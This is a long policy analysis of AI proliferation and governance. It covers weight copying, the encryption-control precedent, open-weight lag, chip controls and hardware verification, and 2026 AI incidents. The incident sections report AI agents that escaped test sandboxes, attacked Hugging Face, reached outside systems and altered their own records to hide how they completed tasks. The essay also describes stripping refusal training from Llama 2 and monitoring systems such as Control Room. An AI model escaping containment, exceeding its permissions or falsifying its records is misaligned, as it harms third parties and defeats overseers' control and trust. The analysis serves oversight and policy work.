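Suppose a government takes three years to write a rule and put it into force. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/7), or about 35, over that period. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^9, or 512. Models that could manage one-hour tasks at the start would, by the end, manage tasks that take about a working week at the slower rate, or about three months of work at the faster one.

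The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. The 3.6 months in METR's latest update gives ten doublings in three years, a factor of 1,024. Changing the doubling time by 10% roughly doubles or halves that factor. METR's estimates for different periods vary by much more than 10%, so nobody knows the trend well enough to forecast AI's abilities three years ahead this way.

A model that can do tasks 512 times as long is not 512 times as dangerous, because harm depends on which tasks it can do, who can use it, and what obstacles they face. Longer horizons in coding did not give novices laboratory skills in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. Danger may also rise in jumps. A horizon could double several times with little effect on security, and then one more improvement could let an agent complete the last step of an attack, where it had always failed.

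The arithmetic is more useful for judging which rules will last. A rule that names a fixed level of ability or computing power can be out of date by the time it takes effect. A duty to report serious accidents, or to pay for the damage a product causes, doesn't depend on how capable the product is. Much of the law Guilmain recommended to the Canadian committee consists of such duties. They may still come too late to prevent a very large first accident, since liability and reporting mostly apply after the harm.

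Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that three years of progress in the laboratory does not bring an equal amount of change in society. Most firms had not reported using AI by mid-2026, and those that did used it for a small share of their work. If harm comes mainly from use, regulators can watch the early adopters, learn from their mistakes and write rules before everyone else follows. This reply is strong for harms that grow with adoption, such as job losses or biased loan decisions. For those harms, the Census series and the hours of work are better warning signs than the time horizon.

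A single user can cause some harms. Suppose that 10,000 organisations have access to a model that can attack computer networks, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it or losing control of it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 63%, even if no bank, school or hospital has adopted the model. The attack on Hugging Face resulted from a single company's test. The risk of such harms depends on how quickly the ability reaches its least careful user, which no survey of firms measures.

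Slow adoption can make these harms worse, because defenders adopt slowly too. If a model can find a security hole in an afternoon but a hospital needs months to install the fix, the attacker benefits from AI's progress long before the hospital does.

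## Evidence on copying: encryption, software and AI model weights

How soon a dangerous ability reaches its least careful user depends partly on how easily people can copy it. A finished AI model is easy to copy, but much harder to build or to run on a large scale. The closest precedent for trying to stop such copying is the American government's attempt in the 1990s to keep encryption software from spreading.

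### Copying, rebuilding and running a model

Copying a model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* in the newsletter Interconnects. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on a portable hard drive and take about three hours to send over a fast office connection.

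Moonshot published these weights, but anyone who wants a closed model's weights has to steal them or be given them. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Companies have since tightened their security. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights, which makes such large files slower to steal.

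Rebuilding a model's abilities takes chips, data and skilled people. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, says the final training run of its V3 model used about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier research and failed experiments. Companies that follow the leaders can save money because they know which methods work. They can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took less than a third of the computation used to train the original GPT-4, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

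Running a model at scale also takes chips, even if the weights are free. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take five Nvidia Rubin chips or ten Huawei Ascend 950DTs, based on the memory sizes in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A thief who wanted the model to do the work of 100,000 people would need a data centre.

A single cyberattack needs far less computing power. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Making 10,000 attempts would therefore cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 or $11,900 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A chip shortage is hardly an obstacle to a criminal who needs one successful break-in, though it is a serious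 one for someone who wants to run many AI workers.

### American controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, it was used mainly by armies and spies, and American law classed encryption products as munitions, which companies could not export without a licence. In the 1970s academics began to publish strong encryption methods, and by the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell them to everybody.

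The government responded by limiting the length of keys in exported products. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion, enough to keep out a curious colleague but not an intelligence agency. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, mostly using idle computers at his workplace and nearby universities.

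By then a much stronger program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), had already spread abroad. It let anyone with a home computer encrypt email. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released it for free in June 1991, and it soon reached other countries after other people put it on the internet. Federal investigators looked into whether he had illegally exported a munition for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

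Books did not need an export licence, so in 1995 MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write. Supporters later printed a newer version, legally took the pages to Europe and scanned them into a computer. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but refused him a licence for a disk with the same code. He sued, and a federal judge ruled against him in 1996.

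The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had more success when he argued that a licence requirement violated his right to free speech. He wanted to publish an encryption method he had devised as a student. A federal judge in California ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals court panel upheld her decision in 1999. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In April 2000, another appeals court held that the constitution protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. These rulings put pressure on the controls, but no court finally struck them down.

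The government had also tried to control encryption through hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but leave a copy of each key with government agencies. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, and the plan soon collapsed.

Meanwhile, American companies were losing sales to foreign ones. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. The year before, a campaign group had built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours, so even the government's more generous limit looked useless. In January 2000 new rules let companies export ordinary products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and let people publish source code online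 if they notified the government.

### Why the end of the controls was tolerable

The controls probably did slow the spread of strong encryption for most of a decade. They had little effect on anyone determined enough to install PGP, but most people use whatever comes with their software. Even many Americans used the weak browser, because Netscape asked them to prove where they lived to download the strong one. How much intelligence agencies gained from this is still secret. The controls also did lasting damage, because some websites kept accepting weak export-strength keys long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using these keys.

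Officials had feared that criminals would use strong encryption to make wiretaps useless. In 2001, the year after the relaxation, American police reported encryption in 16 wiretaps and could still read the messages in all of them. In 2013, out of more than 3,500 wiretaps authorised nationwide, state police encountered encryption in 41 and could not read the messages in nine of those. Investigators could also seize phones, recruit informants or find out who had called whom. The wiretap figures leave out cases in which police did not bother to seek a wiretap. Many officials, particularly those who investigate child abuse, still think that strong encryption does society too much harm.

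People have also benefited greatly from encryption. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* lists online banking, private messages, video calls and company data among the things it now protects. Encryption is mainly a defensive tool, and it heavily favours the defender. A computer can encrypt a bank transfer in a fraction of a second, while breaking the usual kind of key by known methods would take trillions of years.

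The American government failed to stop encryption, and society adapted to it rather well. This gives some support to optimists about AI, because it shows that a control can fail without causing disaster. But the outcome was good largely because encryption could hide a criminal's plan without helping him carry it out. A criminal with PGP still had to act by other means, while an AI agent that breaks into networks could carry out part of the plan for him. Vermeer therefore warns against applying encryption's model of governance to AI that is widely accessible and poses great risks.

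Encryption was also easier to rebuild than a leading AI model is. One capable programmer could write PGP from published mathematics and run it on a home computer. Export rules could not have made the mathematics or the computers scarce, whereas training a leading model still takes thousands of specialised chips. Encryption is therefore a good precedent for what happens after somebody publishes a model's weights, but a poor one for whether governments could stop someone from building the model.

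### What makes weights unlike uranium

Nuclear inspectors can use bookkeeping to detect stolen plutonium because a theft leaves the owner with less of it. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so inspectors taking inventory would find nothing missing. The developer may learn of the theft only from computer logs or when the copy turns up somewhere else.

Anyone with one copy of a model can also make a thousand more, whereas each stolen kilogram of plutonium can go into only one bomb. A developer who keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, ban customers, add new safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights ends these options permanently. Some developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they publish it, but users can undo this training. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most refusals from the largest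 version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, using one graphics chip and less than $200.

Plutonium is more like AI chips than model weights. Soviet spies stole the design of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make plutonium. Stolen weights are more useful than a stolen bomb design because they run on any suitable computer the thief can buy or rent.

The United States briefly had an encryption-style rule for AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Even if it had survived, it would have stopped being effective for any model once somebody published the weights of an equally good one.

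### How far open-weight models lag

The time between a closed model's release and that of an open-weight model that matches it roughly measures how long a few companies can control an ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed models on average since January, up from its earlier figure of three months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

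In July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short computer security tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded amateur could do to ones that require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the network. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

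CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of a closed model from February 2026, and that its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025. Later measurements do not show a steady trend. In October, Barry used Epoch's index of cyber ability to assess the newer GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka (2026) assessed general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one 177 days behind.

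| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

Part of the variation comes from when the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by one day each day afterward because no better open-weight model appeared. A measurement taken just after a release will therefore make containment look harder than one taken just before.

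The choice of tests matters more. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay by people who run a private AI test, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not. But outside companies often run the open-weight models for private tests, and if they run them badly, the gap will look too large. In a joint British and American trial reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages of exploiting real flaws in the Chrome browser. It did beat GLM-5.2, and it did not refuse to help with attacks.

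All these measurements give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, but a hospital's security staff would rather know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the two lags can differ if progress speeds up or slows down. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jumps.

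The evidence indicates that the lead has usually lasted between three months and about a year. The European Union took longer than that just to negotiate its rules for general-purpose models.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

An ability also spreads as it gets cheaper to use. An open-weight model that costs thousands of dollars to use for a task is less dangerous in practice than one that costs a few cents. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics chip match the best models within a year.

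Researchers agree that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling fast, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that prices were falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimates a rate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models. It attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

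AISI's figures show the same disagreement on a small scale. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost about 2.5 times less than Claude Opus 4.6, its closed equivalent from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 45 times less than Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. These are list prices, so they partly reflect each company's target profit margin. Estimates also vary with the test and the period, and a model that is cheap per word can be expensive per task if it writes a lot before answering.

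The disagreement matters for forecasts. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. After two years such an attack would cost about $111 if the price fell 3-fold a year, $10 at 10-fold, and 40 cents at 50-fold. A petty criminal could afford an attack at any of these prices, but only at 40 cents could he attack thousands of targets individually without thinking about cost.

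### One holder or a hundred

If a hundred organisations each hold a copy of the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all of them avoid it is only 37%. The odds are the same when developers make a hundred releases that each carry this risk. This is probably the simplest argument for keeping dangerous weights secret, and it explains why careful management by most holders may not be enough.

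Both of its main assumptions are doubtful. The holders' chances are not independent, because they would all have the same model. Suppose the model is equally likely to be harmless in everyone's hands or to have a flaw that gives each holder a 2% chance of disaster. A single holder still has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster, but the chance that all hundred avoid it rises from 37% to 57%. If the holders always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 99%.

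Dependence can also make things worse. Companies that race one another may all cut their testing, which lowers the 99% itself. An average can also hide a reckless minority, and the weights of an open model are available to anyone who wants them, including the most reckless. If 99 holders each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and the last had a 50% chance, the chance of avoiding one would be only about 50%.

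The other assumption is that anyone with the weights could cause a disaster. Many disasters would also take money, laboratory skill or thousands of chips, and some would require defenders to make mistakes. If only five of the hundred holders could cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one would be 95%. If all hundred could, but better defences halved the risk from each, it would be 61%.

| Assumption | Chance of no disaster |
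|---|---|
| One holder | 99% |
| A hundred independent holders | 37% |
| A hundred holders who may share a flaw | 57% |
| Only five of the hundred able to cause a disaster | 95% |
| A hundred holders, each risk halved by defences | 61% |

The 99% is invented because nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation shows that evidence would be most useful on how many of the people who download a model could do serious harm with it. That number matters more than how many people download it. Society tolerates billions of people having strong encryption because almost none of them could use it to cause a catastrophe.

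### Chips as a controllable input

Governments might be able to limit the number of capable holders by controlling chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to control than data or algorithms: large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, officials can count chips, and very few companies make the best ones. Heninger made a similar point about the supply chain. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

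In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby answers the complaint that nobody can regulate software by arguing that developers have to train a leading model on clusters of chips too large to hide.

AI Frontiers disagrees that chips are equivalent to enriched uranium. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to develop their own. On this view, export controls only delay China, and governments should decide how to use that time.

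American controls on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, fit that description fairly well. They did not stop Chinese companies from building strong models, partly because the companies could rent chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, the American government tightened its rules on these rentals in late 2026. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases because it had less access to chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei's chips, but for one common type of calculation, Nvidia's Rubin chip is about 25 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. American companies have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result.

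That is a forecast based on other outlets' reports, and Raschka's three-month gap in December shows no sign of it yet. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro before the new rules had any effect, so the models of 2027 will be a better test.

Better algorithms would weaken even perfect controls, as they weaken the EU's computing threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 156 of the same chips in four years. Regulators could still limit who reaches the frontier first, but to contain any particular ability they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including those at universities and ordinary companies.

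Published weights weaken chip controls more abruptly, because nobody has to repeat the training. A government could still restrict how many copies someone runs at once, which would make some large-scale misuse harder, but it could do little about the $46 attack.

The chip controls may also make it harder to persuade China not to publish dangerous weights. Mallaby thinks American officials worry too much about staying ahead of China and too little about criminals and terrorists, who would benefit from a Chinese open-weight model as good as Mythos. He would relax the controls somewhat in return for a joint agreement. Hatz reviews a proposal called Chips for Peace, under which countries would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold chips from countries that stay out. It copies the bargain in Eisenhower's nuclear plan and could face the same complaint,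 that a few rich countries set the terms for everyone else.

### Checking an agreement through hardware

Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that checking a treaty on large training runs could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already handled. For that to happen, he argued, engineers would first have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments would have to build a partial system before they needed a complete one.

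Yonadav Shavit described one such method in 2023. Each chip would occasionally record a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on. A developer would declare its training runs and keep records of them. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, compare the recorded fingerprints with the declared runs, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were genuine.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them to train a forbidden model. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of those used for the model is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. But if better algorithms let the country train the same model on 0.1% of its chips, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%. They would also miss any chips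 that the country had smuggled in and never declared, just as nuclear inspectors in Iraq missed a secret enrichment programme.

The technology was still at an early stage in December 2025, when Nvidia announced that it had developed software to track its chips' locations. Customers could choose whether to install it, and a chip's location does not show what it is computing. No agreement between the United States and China appears to require anything like Shavit's scheme. AI Frontiers has published an argument that the two countries need not wait for such technology, because they could instead give human auditors full access to the major AI companies.

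Trust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. In July 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in chips it sold to China. Nvidia denied that there were any and argued against ever adding them, citing the failure of the Clipper chip. Unlike Clipper, a verification system would not need to read anyone's messages, and both sides could examine its design. Still, a country that relied on a rival's chips would have good reason to suspect any feature that reported on their use.

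### Copies in the hands of defenders

Easy copying also helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so they don't have to send confidential data to another company or rely on one that might withdraw its service.

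In the same article, the critic Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch's Firefox experiment supports him. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and GLM-5.3 could exploit it before ordinary users were protected. Browser makers can deliver fixes sooner, since most browsers update themselves. Hospitals install fixes more slowly, and in biology the delay is longer still, because people would need a new vaccine or drug.

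A head start for defenders can therefore be worth more than equal access. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical weakness in two encryption standards designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the method works only for keys far longer than anyone uses and poses no practical threat. It showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government before publishing, and it recommended systems that can switch quickly to another encryption method if one fails. The cryptographers had this head start because nobody outside Anthropic could use the models. If the weights had been public, anyone could have run the same search, and attackers might have been the first to find a more serious weakness.

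## Conditions that would make past success better evidence, and how far AI meets them

Societies that managed earlier technologies often had advantages, such as the cryptographers' head start. The more of these advantages societies also have in managing AI, the better the earlier record is as evidence about AI. Four recur in the case histories, and for each we can say in advance what observation would show that it applies to AI.

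| Condition | Where it mattered | What would show that AI meets it |
|---|---|---|
| People see failures while they are small | Confidential reports by airline pilots | Developers find most incidents before the victims do, tell outsiders within days, and do not repeat them |
| Outside examiners have access, skill and power | The shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant | A developer changes its plans because of a finding that it disputes |
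| Developers stop when safeguards are missing | The recombinant-DNA pause | A developer stops before an accident, at real cost, and restarts on terms that outsiders can check |
| Rival states share a view of the danger | American and Soviet support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Rivals tell each other about their own accidents and accept limits that cost them something |

These tests concern conduct because promises are cheap. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then built more of them.

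### Failures that people see while they are small

AI developers had several accidents in 2026 that could be as useful to them as pilots' reports of near misses were to airlines.

The best-documented incident began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer networks. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment with supposedly no direct internet access. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the models escaped around July 9 and, between July 11 and 13, attacked Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. They were apparently trying to score better on the test. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19.

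An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that the agents also experimented with altering their records to hide how they had completed tasks, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The agents downloaded private code but did no known lasting damage.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by May 26 OpenAI's models had reached the internet from a test environment, and that an internal team noticed. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This warning went unused, much as the one from Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island.

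Other incidents came to light more slowly. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In June an AI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report of this until September. On September 20 an OpenAI agent still in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot.

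| Incident | Began | Outsiders learned the cause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | July 9 | July 21 | 12 days |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agent and outside chatbot | September 20 | By September 25 | 5 days or less |

As warnings, these incidents did relatively little harm. Nobody is known to have died, and companies learned things they could use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way out, and the safeguards on internal tests. OpenAI then built Control Room, a system described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Each research job needs continuing permission to run its model. Staff or a monitoring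 program can withdraw that permission, which stops the model within 35 seconds. The models also stop if Control Room fails. OpenAI says a monitoring program caught the September incident, a clear improvement on July, when the victim noticed first.

OpenAI contained its models poorly. They got out of a closed environment in May, July and September, so noticing the third escape sooner deserves little credit. The attack on Hugging Face stayed small partly because Hugging Face defended itself well, which was luck for OpenAI.

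The models' limited abilities also helped. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents inside four leading companies. It judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs without its developer's permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. If METR was right, such failures may not stay small for long.

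A list of known incidents is also poor evidence of how many occurred. Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every leading developer how often its agents exceeded their permissions in the past year, and how many of those cases it disclosed. Even an honest developer, though, could report only the cases it had found.

Auditors could estimate how many incidents a company's AI monitoring misses by using a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a company's monitoring program flags 40 cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions. Outside reviewers search the same records independently and find 30, of which 20 are also on the company's list. The program therefore caught two thirds of the reviewers' cases. If it also caught two thirds of all cases, the total is 60. The two lists together contain 50 distinct cases, so both searches missed 10. The true total would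 be higher if some cases are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when agents alter their records. No leading developer seems to have published such an estimate. One would be useful, since METR reports that two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found several new weaknesses.

Aviation had mandatory accident investigation and a reporting system that protected people who admitted mistakes. AI incident reporting still depends mostly on the companies, which have so far chosen to publish embarrassing facts, though some of them months late. Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws of California, Illinois and New York, so a company could legally have kept a similar one quiet. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a bill that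 would have a federal agency write security standards for AI agents, but calls Washington slow to respond.

### Examiners with access, skill and power

Expert reviewers criticised management at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for years, but little changed until a public regulator shut the plant down. The reviewers had access and skill but not enough power to force changes. AI's outside examiners are in roughly the same position at the end of 2026.

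Until recently, outside experts mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident in July, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, and nobody can test those by questioning a model. Apollo's business is testing AI models, and it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

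In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By October 15 six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

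Those terms improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of an earlier report, was based only on the report itself. Anthropic could have blocked its publication but made no redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. For example, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

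Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right that six people will miss things, but the American nuclear regulator often keeps only two or three resident inspectors at a plant. Those inspectors matter because a federal agency backs them and can close the plant.

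A more serious problem is that AI companies select their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they examine or depend on it financially. That addresses financial pressure but not the company's control over access. An evaluator who publishes something very damaging might not be invited back, and could worry about this without anyone mentioning it.

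Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its pace of development. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would help other developers go faster, increasing the very risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable, but the public still has to take METR's word. The nuclear industry's reviewers also kept their grades secret, but this was more acceptable because a public regulator inspected the same plants.

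A disagreement between METR and Anthropic bears on the test in the table. Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold for faster AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low but thought that they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. METR could only publish its opinion, whereas an examiner with the power to decide could have settled the matter. Anthropic did delay its next model, but it had disclosed the delay to investors before METR's review appeared, so the published review did not cause it.

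The European Union has the most formal power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Constantin notes that the rules may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed for most of the attack on Hugging Face. The law applies mainly to models that companies put on the market, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that had not yet reached it.

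American powers are weaker or take effect later. Illinois will require audits from 2028. If the time horizons of leading models doubled every four months, they would grow more than tenfold between the Hugging Face attack and the start of 2028. In September 2026 six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a review by board members. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. But the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

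The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but doubts they will constrain companies much, since a company could satisfy the rules with a risk report that reveals little. He also thinks that AI companies have not given evaluators everything they promised. Amodei wants a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A report carried by Rep. Lieu's office describes similar proposals from members of Congress, one bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models and another that would require audits by accredited firms.

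Examiners are now skilled, and at least one company gives them good access. AI still does not meet this condition, because no developer is known to have changed its plans over a finding it disputed.

### Developers who stop

AI developers have usually stopped only after something went wrong, whereas biologists paused recombinant-DNA research in 1974 before anything had gone wrong. In some respects, AI developers have still done better than Boeing, which kept the 737 MAX flying after its first crash.

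After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training aimed at new products for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. The September incident led to a broader halt, the second in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

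The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had set. This case comes closest to passing the test, since OpenAI acted before customers could get hurt and gave up sales to do it. But OpenAI made the decision privately, the public learned of it through a newspaper, and the company can reverse it at any time.

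Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one does not, the careless one takes the lead, and the world may be worse off. But a pledge is most useful when several companies are close together, and in that situation none of them has a significant lead, so under this exception none would have to stop.

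In November Anthropic nevertheless delayed the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is about half its lead. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

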